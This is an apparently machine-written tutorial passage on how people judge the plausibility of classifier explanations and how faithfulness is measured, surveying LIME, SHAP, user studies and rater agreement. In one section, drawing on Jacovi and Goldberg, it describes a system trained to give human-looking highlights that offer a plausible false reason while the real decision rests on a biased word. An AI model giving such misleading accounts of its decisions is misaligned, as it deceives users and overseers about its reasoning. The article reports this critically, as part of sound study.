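# Human judgement of whether a classifier's decision is plausible, and numerical tests of its explanations

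## What makes a decision plausible and an explanation faithful

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that sort medical scans into "tumour" and "no tumour". Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Most also give a probability for each class, but few give a reason for their decision. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce an explanation afterwards, often a short list of the words, image regions or measurements that mattered most. A person can judge whether such a list makes sense as grounds for the decision, but that judgement is weak evidence of whether the classifier actually used those grounds.

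### Features, scores and rationales

A feature is a piece of the input that can count for or against a class, such as a word, an image region or a patient's age. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation shows a doctor a few features: the patient's sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can then use their medical knowledge to accept or reject the prediction.

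The LIME method finds the weights by making many altered copies of the input, each with some features missing, and recording the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights, called attribution scores, measure how much each feature pushed the classifier towards or away from its decision. They only need to be accurate for inputs close to the original, since a short list of weights could hardly describe a complex model everywhere.

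In another family of methods the scores have to add up. Lundberg and Lee set out the rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper behind the method SHAP:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the input $x$, $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, $M$ is the number of features, and $\phi_0$ is the base value to which the scores are added. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the base value is typically the model's average output, or its output for an empty input such as a blank text.

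In an invented example, a customer review reads "cheap mount and the fit was poor", and a classifier puts it in the class "negative" with probability 0.90. The base value is 0.50, and the scores are +0.25 for "fit", +0.20 for "poor", −0.05 for "cheap" and 0 for the other words. The base value and the scores add up to the classifier's probability (0.50 + 0.25 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.90). The negative score for "cheap" means that the word pushed the classifier slightly towards "positive", as it might if many customers in the training data were pleased with the low price.

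Often the reader sees only a rationale, a set of features that a person or an explanation method has picked out as the reasons for a decision. Explanation A for the mount review consists of the two words with the highest scores, "fit" and "poor". Explanation B, from another method, consists of "cheap" and "poor", which are also the words a person would pick.

We can't use the sum to choose between A and B, because scores of +0.20 for "cheap", +0.20 for "poor" and 0 for "fit" would also bring the total to 0.90. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores satisfies three conditions, one of which is this sum. But their proof assumes a fixed value function, which is a rule for what counts as the model's output when only some of the features are present. For example, the rule might delete a missing word, blank it out or replace it with another word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*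 (2026) points out that the theorem leaves this choice open and that the choice affects the scores. Two methods can therefore both produce scores that add up correctly and still disagree about why the classifier's decision on the mount was negative.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing models, that plausibility and faithfulness, two terms from earlier work, should be kept distinct. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They complained that many papers conflated the two or evaluated one without saying which. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) still adopts their distinction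 when it evaluates explanations of a classifier for legal texts.

A decision can also be plausible, meaning that it seems reasonable to a person given what they know. Its plausibility is separate from that of the explanation. "Negative" is a sensible verdict on the mount review, whichever explanation comes with it. Explanation A is a less sensible reason for that verdict, because "fit" by itself is neither praise nor complaint.

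People seem to make the two judgements separately. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) showed 26 participants a model's predictions and explanations and asked them to think aloud while guessing whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which profession a biography described. Some comments were about the outcome alone. One participant knew that hauling goods pays truck drivers well, and said he or she would ignore the prediction. Other comments were about features. One participant agreed with the model's prediction but objected to the explanation, "surprised by the magnitude" of the weight on age.

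The two judgements also affect each other. Another participant saw the prediction "professor" beside highlighted medical words, reasoned that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted both the prediction and the explanation. The explanation changed what the participant took "professor" to mean, which made the decision more plausible to them. An interviewer who asks only "does this make sense?" will not know which of the two judgements the answer refers to.

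Plausibility also depends on the user's knowledge and biases, according to Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*. They give the example of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights, when on comparable scales, explain the model faithfully, but a layperson may not understand them.

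Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one. Comparing explanations with reasons that people wrote in advance does not measure faithfulness either, since those reasons describe what the model should do. Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions also fails. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

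That leaves evidence from the model itself, and here the trouble is that nobody has a standard definition of a model's "reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the existing tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method whose explanations jump about between near-identical inputs with the same output is then unfaithful.
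- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. Under this assumption a list of scores can be faithful, and one can check it by deleting the high-scoring parts.

They do not claim that any of these assumptions is true. The assumption that parts of the input contribute independently seems especially doubtful for text, because a classifier might react to "fit was poor" as a phrase, and then no division of the credit between "fit" and "poor" is exactly right. Most perturbation tests, which remove or change features and record how the model's output responds, still rely on this assumption. Two such measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the tester removes the rationale, and a larger fall counts as more faithful. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps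 only the rationale, and a smaller fall is better.

Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted researchers to stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counterexample will eventually find one. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is faithful enough for the intended use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view, in which "faithful" and "unfaithful" are the two ends of a scale.

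### Three questions about a feature

A feature-level question is about one named feature. Three such questions are easy to confuse: whether the feature should count, which class it should count towards, and whether it did count for this model.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses "relevance" for knowledge of whether a feature should count, and gives the example that race should have no part in predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses "mechanism" for knowledge of whether a feature should make the predicted outcome more or less likely. Someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely may object to a model that predicts reoffending because a defendant is educated. People can make both judgements without having seen the model, but their knowledge of crime or education doesn't tell them whether the model used the feature.

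For the mount review, the answers might look like this if the attribution scores describe the classifier correctly:

| Word | Should it count? (a person's answer) | Which way? (a person's answer) | Did it count? (evidence about the model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | Yes | Towards "negative" | Slightly, towards "positive" |
| fit | Not by itself | Neither way | Strongly, towards "negative" |
| poor | Yes | Towards "negative" | Yes, towards "negative" |

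The answers all match only for "poor". Someone inspecting the classifier would want to find the mismatches on "cheap" and "fit", which requires both kinds of information.

Chen, Feng and colleagues give a formal version of this point. They write $f$ for the true rule that links inputs to classes, $g$ for the model's rule, and $z$ for model error, which is 1 wherever $f(x) \neq g(x)$ and 0 elsewhere. Explanation methods compute their output from $g$, so a person can learn about $g$ from an explanation. But once the person has seen the prediction, the explanation by itself adds no information about $f$ or $z$. They give the example of an alien who knows no human language and must sort texts by topic. From a highlight on "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of characters with the class "sports", but not whether the connection is a good one. To spot an error,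 a person has to compare what the explanation shows about the model with some knowledge of the task.

That knowledge can be wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues discuss a model that detects fake hotel reviews and gives weight to the word "Chicago". Most people would say that a city's name should not count, but it may carry real information about deception, at least in that dataset. The fake reviews came from paid writers describing Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out specifics such as the street or the neighbourhood. When a person says that a feature should not count, that judgement is only as reliable as their beliefs about the task.

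### The four combinations

Some plausible explanations are faithful and others are not, and the same is true of implausible ones. Suppose again that the scores for the mount review are right, so that explanation A is faithful and explanation B is not.

Most users hope for an explanation that is both faithful and plausible. It shows them what the model did, and what the model did seems sensible. But the decision can still be wrong. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) calls a plausible explanation of a wrong decision a misleading explanation, and the definition does not exclude faithful explanations. People generally take good reasons as a sign of a true conclusion, so a faithful explanation of a reasonable-looking mistake can still persuade them that the decision is correct.

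Faithful but implausible explanations are useful because they can expose faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94% of unseen examples right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the class "atheism". The classifier had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the class in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task. The accuracy figure did not reveal this because the test posts had the same headers. Anyone who knew what the words meant could see the problem from the explanation, and the counts from the training data make it unlikely that the explanation was an artefact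 of LIME.

Explanation A helps in a similar way on a smaller scale. A reader who sees "fit" among the reasons may wonder whether the classifier would also mark down a customer who praised a perfect fit, and can test this. Still, implausibility is a reason to investigate further, and the "Chicago" case shows that investigating may teach the person something about the task.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation ends that inquiry early. Explanation B offers "cheap" and "poor", the reader accepts them, and nobody discovers that "cheap" counted against the decision or that "fit" contributed most to it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and who believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" in that setting. *Enhancing Understanding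 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the warning for language models, whose persuasive explanations can hide spurious correlations, especially where the stakes are high. Such explanations are also easy to produce. A separate text generator trained on reasons that people wrote will produce reasons that sound like theirs, with no guarantee of any link to the classifier.

An explanation that is both implausible and unfaithful might consist of "mount" and "the", two words with scores of 0. It probably does less harm than a plausible but unfaithful one, since few readers would act on it. It can still make readers distrust a sound classifier, because they can't tell whether the explanation or the classifier is at fault. Someone who has only the input, the decision and the explanation can judge whether the explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful.

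The two properties can also conflict. *CAuSE* (2025), which presents a method for generating written explanations of classifiers' decisions, describes a meme that people had labelled as not offensive and a classifier had labelled as offensive. The method's explanation was that the meme promoted harmful stereotypes. This agrees with the classifier but would score poorly if compared with an explanation written by a person. The example is only weak evidence of a conflict, because *CAuSE* measures faithfulness mainly by whether the explainer's predictions match the classifier's, and an explanation can match the predicted class without giving the classifier's actual reasons for it.

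### Plausibility as a goal

In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue against requiring faithfulness first and then making explanations as plausible as possible, which is one response to the concern that plausible explanations can hide bad models. They call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

Their test case is a classifier in two parts. A selector picks out some words of the text, and a predictor then decides from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation, since the predictor provably saw nothing else. (They usually call the words a "rationale". Jacovi and Goldberg dislike the term because it suggests human intent, and prefer "highlight".)

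In an invented example, a reviewer calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short, but the system wrongly marks the review as negative. Suppose that in the training data "Iran" predicts negative reviews even more reliably than "disappointed" does, and that changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the decision. But the developers trained the selector to imitate highlights made by people, who avoid giving a country's name as a reason. So the selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", but passes on "disappointed". The predictor then also outputs "negative", because in training that highlight appeared when the selector had already chosen that label. The user sees a sensible word and what looks like an understandable mistake, although the decision was really based on prejudice in the data.

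People explain things to learn, check each other's understanding, teach, assign blame, justify and persuade. The user of a classifier wants to understand how it reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct, even when it is. A system built to be plausible is designed to persuade, which differs from what the user wants. This matters most when the model is wrong. If the model in the example had really overreacted to "disappointed", it would only have made a mistake. Instead, the system also gives a false reason for its mistake, which Jacovi and Goldberg compare to a lie. The comparison holds even if the system has no intent to deceive, because a training objective that rewards human-looking highlights is enough to produce such false reasons.

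Jacovi and Goldberg argue that implausible highlights from such systems fail because users misunderstand how they work, and that choosing more convincing words would not correct the misunderstanding. They are answering the objection that plausibility may be a safeguard, since some highlights are useless precisely because they are implausible. Their own experiment provides evidence for that objection. They tried to predict the decisions of three two-part systems from the positions of the highlighted words alone. They reached between 35% and 42% on news articles in four classes, where guessing gives 25%, and between 52% and 63% on short film reviews in two classes. The pattern of positions may therefore encode the class, although they concede that the result does not prove that the predictors use it.

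Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of steps. The predictor first classifies the full text, the selector then picks out words that support the decision, and a final check confirms that those words alone lead to the same class. The user knows that the selected words are evidence for a decision already made. Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly redefine faithfulness as an accurate account of the causal chain behind the decision, and also require that the chain be the kind of process people take it to be. The user then judges whether the steps are reasonable.

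This seems right as an argument against optimising for plausibility, but plausibility judgements can still be used as a measurement. Asking people whether "fit" should count against a mount does no harm and may expose a shortcut. If an explanation method were rewarded for giving the words people would pick, however, explanation B would beat explanation A without any change to the classifier. Jin, Li and Hamarneh go further in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* and recommend against using plausibility even to evaluate explanation methods, though they accept it as an intermediate step in measuring whether explanations are useful.

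## Studies that ask people about individual features

Most user studies ask people about an explanation as a whole. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people looked at altered versions of an input, with the changed features highlighted, and one of the questions was "Is the provided explanation plausible?" If someone answers "definitely no", the researcher doesn't know which feature they objected to. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), a study of image models, comes a little closer to asking about individual features. Its 100 participants rated how many of the concepts in an explanation were relevant to the task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), but a rating of 3 doesn't identify the irrelevant concepts. If researchers ask about each feature separately, they can compare each answer with that feature's attribution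 score.

### Choosing the features

The choice of features can largely determine the result. If researchers ask about the features with the highest attribution scores, people are judging the model's main reasons. If researchers pick features because they look odd, approval will almost certainly be low. The choice of decisions matters too, since a sample of only correct decisions can't show whether people find the reasons for mistakes less plausible.

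The question also has to specify whether it is about the feature in general or in one input. In the invented mount review, "fit" is right next to "was poor". Someone reading that sentence may say that "fit" should count, while someone thinking about car-product reviews in general may say that it shouldn't.

People also need to understand the feature. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, describe their work with child-welfare screeners, who decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse. The screeners saw a model's risk score and the features that contributed to it. Most of their confusion and distrust came from the features. Some had confusing wording, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed unrelated to the risk. A screener might well answer "should not count" for both kinds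 of feature, but only the objection to food aid is a judgement of plausibility.

One remedy is to ask about understanding separately. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire for doing so. The researchers drafted it from earlier research, revised it after expert interviews, two focus groups and a pilot with 89 people, then tested it on 1,440 participants. It has eight statements for a numerical feature and nine for a categorical one, and people rate their agreement with each on a five-point scale. For a customer's credit score in a loan decision, some statements concern understanding, such as "I know what this feature measures." Three concern the link to the outcome: whether the feature should be used to predict it, whether the feature is important for it, and whether its influence is fair. Answers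 to these three can differ, since someone might accept that an applicant's postcode helps to predict missed payments and still think it unfair to use it. Rossberg and colleagues note that the questionnaire does not measure whether a feature causes the outcome.

They average all the answers into one score, which mixes plausibility with understanding. Suppose a person understands the credit score perfectly, giving 5 to each of the five statements about understanding, but rejects it as a reason, giving 1 to each of the three statements about the outcome. That person's average is 3.5. A person who half understands the feature and half approves of it, giving four 4s and four 3s, has the same average. To measure plausibility, a researcher would have to report the three statements about the outcome separately.

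### Wording the question

Four formats are common. Applied to the mount review, they might look like this:

| Format | Question | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Should "fit" count when someone sorts this review? | Whether people accept the word as a reason, but not for which class or how strongly |
| Direction | Does "cheap" point towards "negative", towards "positive" or neither way? | Which class people expect the word to support |
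| Graded relevance | How relevant is "poor" to the decision, from 1 to 5? | How strongly people connect the word with the task, but not with which class |
| Paired choice | Which is the better reason for "negative": "fit" and "poor", or "cheap" and "poor"? | Which rationale people prefer, even if they think both are bad |

The answers to all four record what people expect of a sensible decision, not whether those expectations are right or what the classifier did.

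A yes/no question about whether a word should count would miss the mismatch on "cheap", since people think the word should count and it did. Only a question about which way the word should count would reveal the mismatch. That question needs separate answers for "neither way" and "not sure", so that people who judge a word irrelevant aren't grouped with people who have no judgement.

Graded relevance ratings, like yes/no answers, don't show which class a feature's value favours. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, asked people to rate from 1 to 10 how relevant a property such as cap shape is for telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. Someone could give cap shape a 9 without knowing whether a conical cap suggests that a mushroom is poisonous. For films, they asked about a specific condition, "Academy Award Winner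 or Nominee", and offered five answers, from a strong influence towards a good rating to a strong influence towards a bad one, with no influence in the middle. This format records both direction and strength, so it is probably the best match for an attribution score, which has a sign and a size.

Paired choices can pick up differences that ratings miss. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used their questionnaire on two datasets, one about phone customers who might switch provider and a medical one about body measurements that might reveal whether someone smokes. For each dataset, they trained one model on the five most informative features and another on five features that were both informative and easy to understand. They turned the models' SHAP scores into short written explanations,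 which 59 people rated on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with the more understandable features scored only 1.03 points higher for the phone data and 0.08 higher for the medical data, and neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw the explanations in pairs and picked the one they understood better from each pair. They chose the version with the more understandable features 185 times out of 300 for the phone data and 200 times out of 300 for the medical data.

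Some people consistently gave higher ratings than others. In the phone data, these differences made up 55% of the variation that the type of explanation did not account for, and in the medical data they made up 80%. They cancel out in a paired choice, because each person judges both explanations by the same standard. This can't fully explain the result, however, because the statistical analysis of the ratings already allowed for such differences. The two groups also answered different questions. The raters responded to ten statements about general quality, including whether the explanation was interesting, while the others judged only which explanation they understood better. The result favours paired choices for detecting small differences, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the format.

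### Choosing the people

Almost anyone who shops online can judge the word "poor" in a review, but few people can judge a blood test. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), an earlier trial of the same questionnaire, recommends asking the group that will receive the explanations, so that patients rate the features in explanations for patients and doctors rate those for doctors. But because the trial was a proof of concept, its participants were recruited through personal networks and did not have to belong to the intended audience.

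Experts know of legitimate reasons that lay people would reject, but they may also share the mistaken beliefs of their profession. Reporting the two groups' answers separately is therefore useful, since a feature that only lay people reject may just need explaining.

The number of answers per feature also matters. In the larger study of October 2026, Rossberg and colleagues gave each participant only half of the features, to prevent fatigue, and collected about 30 ratings for each one. Other studies collect only five. With five answers coded 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", one changed answer moves a word's average by 0.2. Researchers need separate checks to find out whether the same people would answer the same way a week later, or would approve of randomly chosen features just as readily.

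### Turning answers into a score

Suppose ten people answer the direction question for the three words in the mount review that have nonzero attribution scores. Each answer counts as +1 if it agrees with the predicted class, "negative", −1 if it points to "positive", and 0 otherwise. The answers below are invented.

| Word | Towards "negative" | Neither or not sure | Towards "positive" | Mean answer | Attribution score |
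|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 7 | 2 | 1 | +0.6 | −0.05 |
| fit | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | +0.25 |
| poor | 10 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | +0.20 |

One way to get a single score for the decision is to weight each word's mean answer by its attribution score:

$$P = \frac{\sum_i \phi_i e_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

Here $e_i$ is the mean answer for word $i$ and $\phi_i$ is its attribution score, which is positive if the word pushed towards the predicted class. The result lies between −1, where everyone expected the opposite of every push, and +1, where everyone expected every push. For the mount review,

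$$P = \frac{0.25 \times 0 + 0.20 \times 1.0 - 0.05 \times 0.6}{0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05} = \frac{0.17}{0.50} = 0.34$$

The score is low mainly because half of the total weight belongs to "fit", and people had no shared expectation about that word. "Cheap" lowers the score only slightly because the classifier gave it little weight. A researcher looking for faults should keep the table as well as the score, because the score doesn't show that "cheap" is the only word whose effect was the opposite of what most people expected.

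If the reader sees only a rationale, there are no attribution scores to use as weights, and the simplest score is the plain average of the words' mean answers. Explanation B ("cheap" and "poor") then scores 0.8 and explanation A ("fit" and "poor") only 0.5, although the classifier hardly used "cheap" and used it in the opposite direction. If researchers instead score a rationale by the word with the highest mean answer, A and B tie at 1.0. Both rules are defensible but rank the explanations differently, so researchers should choose one before they see the answers.

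Some researchers use lists of features instead of asking people. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) simulates plausibility labels from sets of relevant and irrelevant features. For a cancer dataset, the relevant features come from clinical guidelines. For a dataset of face photographs, the irrelevant features include smiling, glasses and blond hair, which are poor grounds for deciding someone's gender. Such lists cost little and are consistent, but they can't capture disagreement like that over "fit", where two people gave one answer, two gave the opposite answer and six declined to choose.

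### Words that seem to point the wrong way

People's expectations are sometimes a poor guide to how a word should count as evidence. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, tested this with 300 online participants who had all shopped online and written reviews. They trained classifiers on Amazon reviews from five product categories, counting one-star reviews as negative and five-star reviews as positive. Each classifier was a logistic regression, a linear model that converts its weighted sum into a probability, so the sign of a word's weight showed whether the word counted towards a positive or a negative prediction.

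"Problems" had a positive weight in one of these classifiers. People who like a product often write "no more problems" or "without any problems". Unhappy customers write "problems with" or "problems since", but they also use many other words that reveal their opinion. The classifier scored words one at a time, so it could not represent the phrase "no problems". It could only use the fact that, given the other words in a review, a good rating was more likely when "problems" appeared. This regularity in how customers write also holds for reviews outside the classifier's training data.

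Similarly, "fit" predicts a bad rating in reviews of car products, because customers expect parts to fit and mostly mention the fit when a part doesn't. "Minutes" predicts good ratings for car products, where people write that something took five minutes to install, but bad ratings for pet products, where they write that something broke within minutes.

In the first part of the study, each participant saw ten words and answered the question "Which sentiment is each word more likely to convey?" with "positive", "negative" or "not sure". Five people judged each of 600 words. Qu and colleagues used the answers mainly to check a language model they were using to pick out words likely to seem odd. The model's estimates closely matched the human answers.

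In the second part, each participant judged four words that the language model had marked as unintuitive. Participants moved a slider towards "positive" or "negative", and it had no midpoint, so they had to choose one. They then described situations in which a reviewer would use the word that way, and answered yes or no when asked whether the AI system should treat the word as strong evidence for the sentiment they had chosen.

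The researchers took the sign of the classifier's weight as the right answer to the question about direction. For the yes/no question they used ablation, which meant removing a word from the classifier and measuring the loss of performance. They kept only words whose removal caused a statistically significant loss, so the right answer was "yes" for every word, though the participants didn't know this. To get credit on the yes/no question, a participant had to say "yes" and also have the direction right.

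Without any help, participants got the direction right 50% of the time and earned credit on the yes/no question 25% of the time, no better than guessing. Five other groups, of 50 people each, received different kinds of help: a sample of reviews containing the word, a set of typical phrases, a pie chart with the shares of positive and negative reviews containing the word, or the pie chart with either the reviews or the phrases. The table shows where each kind of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

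| Help | Right direction | Right direction and "yes" | Valid situations described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pie chart alone led people to answer correctly, but they were no better at describing why a reviewer would use the word that way, and they did not find the system more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. People who also saw phrases could often give a reason. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept that a model is doing the right thing without understanding why. None of the help made people more confident in their answers.

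The study shows convincingly that a feature can seem wrong to people and still be informative. It gives weaker evidence that explanations improve people's judgement of which features a classifier should use. "Yes" was always the right answer, so participants who just became more willing to say yes after seeing some data would also have scored better. Including a few words that didn't help the classifier would have made it possible to distinguish better judgement from greater willingness to agree.

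Ablation also has a limitation here, because it shows that a word helps the classifier on reviews from the same source, and a shortcut would pass that test too. For example, the newsgroup data of Ribeiro and colleagues contains the header word "Posting". A pie chart of the classes of posts containing it would be very persuasive, and removing the word might well lower accuracy on the test posts. By this standard, the system should rely on "Posting". To distinguish it from "problems", someone has to understand why the word goes with the class and decide whether that reason belongs to the task. The phrases in this study give people information they can use to decide, but the pie chart does not.

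### Why longer rules can seem more plausible

A feature's effect on plausibility can also depend on what people see beside it. Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five crowdsourced experiments on this, with 390 participants and 2,958 judgements. They used rules, each consisting of one or more conditions and a class. For example, one rule classed a mushroom as edible if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. The alternative rule classed a mushroom as edible based on its smell alone. The experiments tested the assumption, common among machine learning researchers, that people prefer the shorter of two such rules.

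The researchers generated 158 pairs of rules about four topics: traffic accidents by country, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The two rules in a pair usually applied to about the same number of cases and were about equally accurate, so neither was clearly the better predictor. Participants said which rule was more plausible, on a five-point scale from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. A dictionary definition of "plausible" stayed on the screen, and the instructions said that participants didn't need to check the facts. Participants could understand the topics but could not reliably judge the rules from their own knowledge, so the design measures what seems convincing to people who don't know the answer.

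The test of length used 1,002 of the judgements. The researchers measured the link between length and preference with Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. People tended to prefer the longer rule for mushrooms (0.37) and cities (0.20), and showed no clear preference for traffic (0.05) or films (−0.01). They did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects. The mushroom result, the strongest, comes from only ten pairs of rules.

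Fürnkranz and colleagues looked for causes in the psychology of judgement. One candidate is the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman illustrated with a puzzle. People read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the longer description, although it can't be more likely than the shorter one, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail makes the description more typical of Linda, and people mistake typicality for probability. A longer rule may seem more plausible for the same reason if its extra conditions fit people's idea of, say, an edible mushroom.

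People may also misread "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, both groups are welcome. A person who reads a rule this way will think that each added condition makes it cover more cases, when it covers fewer or the same number. The researchers repeated the test with extra screening questions that only people who read "and" in the logical sense would pass. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) and shrank to 0.28 for mushrooms, which suggests that misreading was part of the cause. But the extra questions also raised the failure rate from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. The people who remained may have been more careful readers, which could also explain part of the drop.

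Another experiment tested whether people neglect sample size. Some participants saw how many films each rule applied to and how often it was right. In one pair, one rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the other for 29 of 55 (53%). The percentages are almost the same, but the one based on 995 films is much more reliable. People's preferences correlated with the percentage (τ = 0.24) but not significantly with the number of films. When people see statistics alongside a feature, a high percentage from a few cases may therefore make the feature seem more plausible than it should.

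The researchers also asked separate groups of people how relevant individual features and conditions were, and compared those ratings with the preferences between whole rules. For cities, people preferred rules whose conditions were more relevant, whether the researchers used the average relevance (0.29) or that of the most relevant condition (0.31). For mushrooms, where people had rated general properties such as cap shape, they preferred rules with a more relevant best property (0.27) but slightly preferred those with a lower average (−0.11). It seems that one highly relevant condition can make people prefer a rule, even if its other conditions are weak. Some of these figures are based on few ratings, only 92 for mushrooms.

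If people generally judge this way, questions about whole rationales will often fail to expose a bad feature. Explanations A and B for the mount review both contain "poor", and a reader who is satisfied by one good reason would accept either without thinking much about "fit" or "cheap". Asking about each word separately avoids this. If a study compares whole rationales, they should be equally long.

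The researchers found no clear support for a further suggestion, that people prefer rules with conditions they recognise. They used links between Wikipedia articles to estimate how well known a condition was, and this did not significantly predict preferences. They also acknowledge that they had no psychologist to help with the design and no expert participants; an expert on mushrooms might well prefer the rule about smell.

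### Features proposed by a language model

The studies so far used words from a text or columns in an existing dataset as features. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) used a language model, GPT-4o, to generate them. They gave it a short description of a task and 40 sample texts, and it proposed features that might help, such as whether a message to a bank mentions a card. A smaller model then filled in each feature's value for every text. The researchers did this for five tasks, including detecting hate speech and sorting reports of food hazards.

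They then surveyed 41 business people, researchers and students. Each respondent read about one of the tasks and rated 20 proposed features from 1 ("not relevant") to 5 ("relevant"), so each of the 100 features received about eight ratings. The mean rating was at least 4 for 27 features, between 3 and 4 for 50, between 2 and 3 for 19, and below 2 for 4. Balek and colleagues conclude that the language model rarely proposes anything completely irrelevant. They add that users may not be able to identify a feature's quality precisely, only whether it seems relevant to them.

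That caution is justified, because a feature may contribute little even if it sounds relevant, and useful features may be suspect. In the food reports, the company's name had the strongest statistical link to the type of hazard. Few people would call that a good reason for deciding whether a hazard is biological or chemical. The link may be partly an artefact, since a company that appears in only one report will match that report's hazard type perfectly. Another strong feature was the language model's own guess at the type of hazard. People would call this relevant, but as an explanation it nearly repeats the decision.

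Respondents also judged features by their names, which may not describe the values accurately. For two datasets of research articles, Balek and colleagues chose some features by hand and used a language model to fill in the values. One was "grammar", meaning whether an article's abstract contained grammatical errors. The model's values correlated only weakly with the results of a standard grammar checker (0.14). They also correlated with the grades that experts had given the articles (0.22), while the grammar checker's results did not. The model's values were evidently useful for predicting the grades, but they may not have measured grammar. A person who approves of "grammar" as a reason for a low grade may therefore be approving of something the classifier did not use.

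## Checking that the questions measure plausibility

Researchers who ask people about features need to check the reliability and validity of the answers. Reliability is how consistent the answers are, between people or for the same person at different times. Validity is how well the answers measure what the researcher claims to measure. Consistent answers can still be invalid. Suppose ten people all say yes when asked whether "poor" is relevant in the invented mount review. Five of them mean that the word is a good reason to call a review negative, and the other five mean that the classifier probably used it. The answers are perfectly consistent, but only the first five people have judged plausibility.

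### Agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of features on which two people give the same answer. This is hard to interpret because some agreement happens by chance. Two people who toss coins to answer yes/no questions will agree about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

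$D_o$, the observed disagreement, is how often two answers about the same feature differ. $D_e$, the expected disagreement, is how often two answers drawn at random from all the answers, regardless of feature, would differ. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees, about 0 when people agree about as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two people judge ten features, each says yes to five, and they agree on eight:

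| | Second person: yes | Second person: no |
|---|---|---|
| First person: yes | 4 | 1 |
| First person: no | 1 | 4 |
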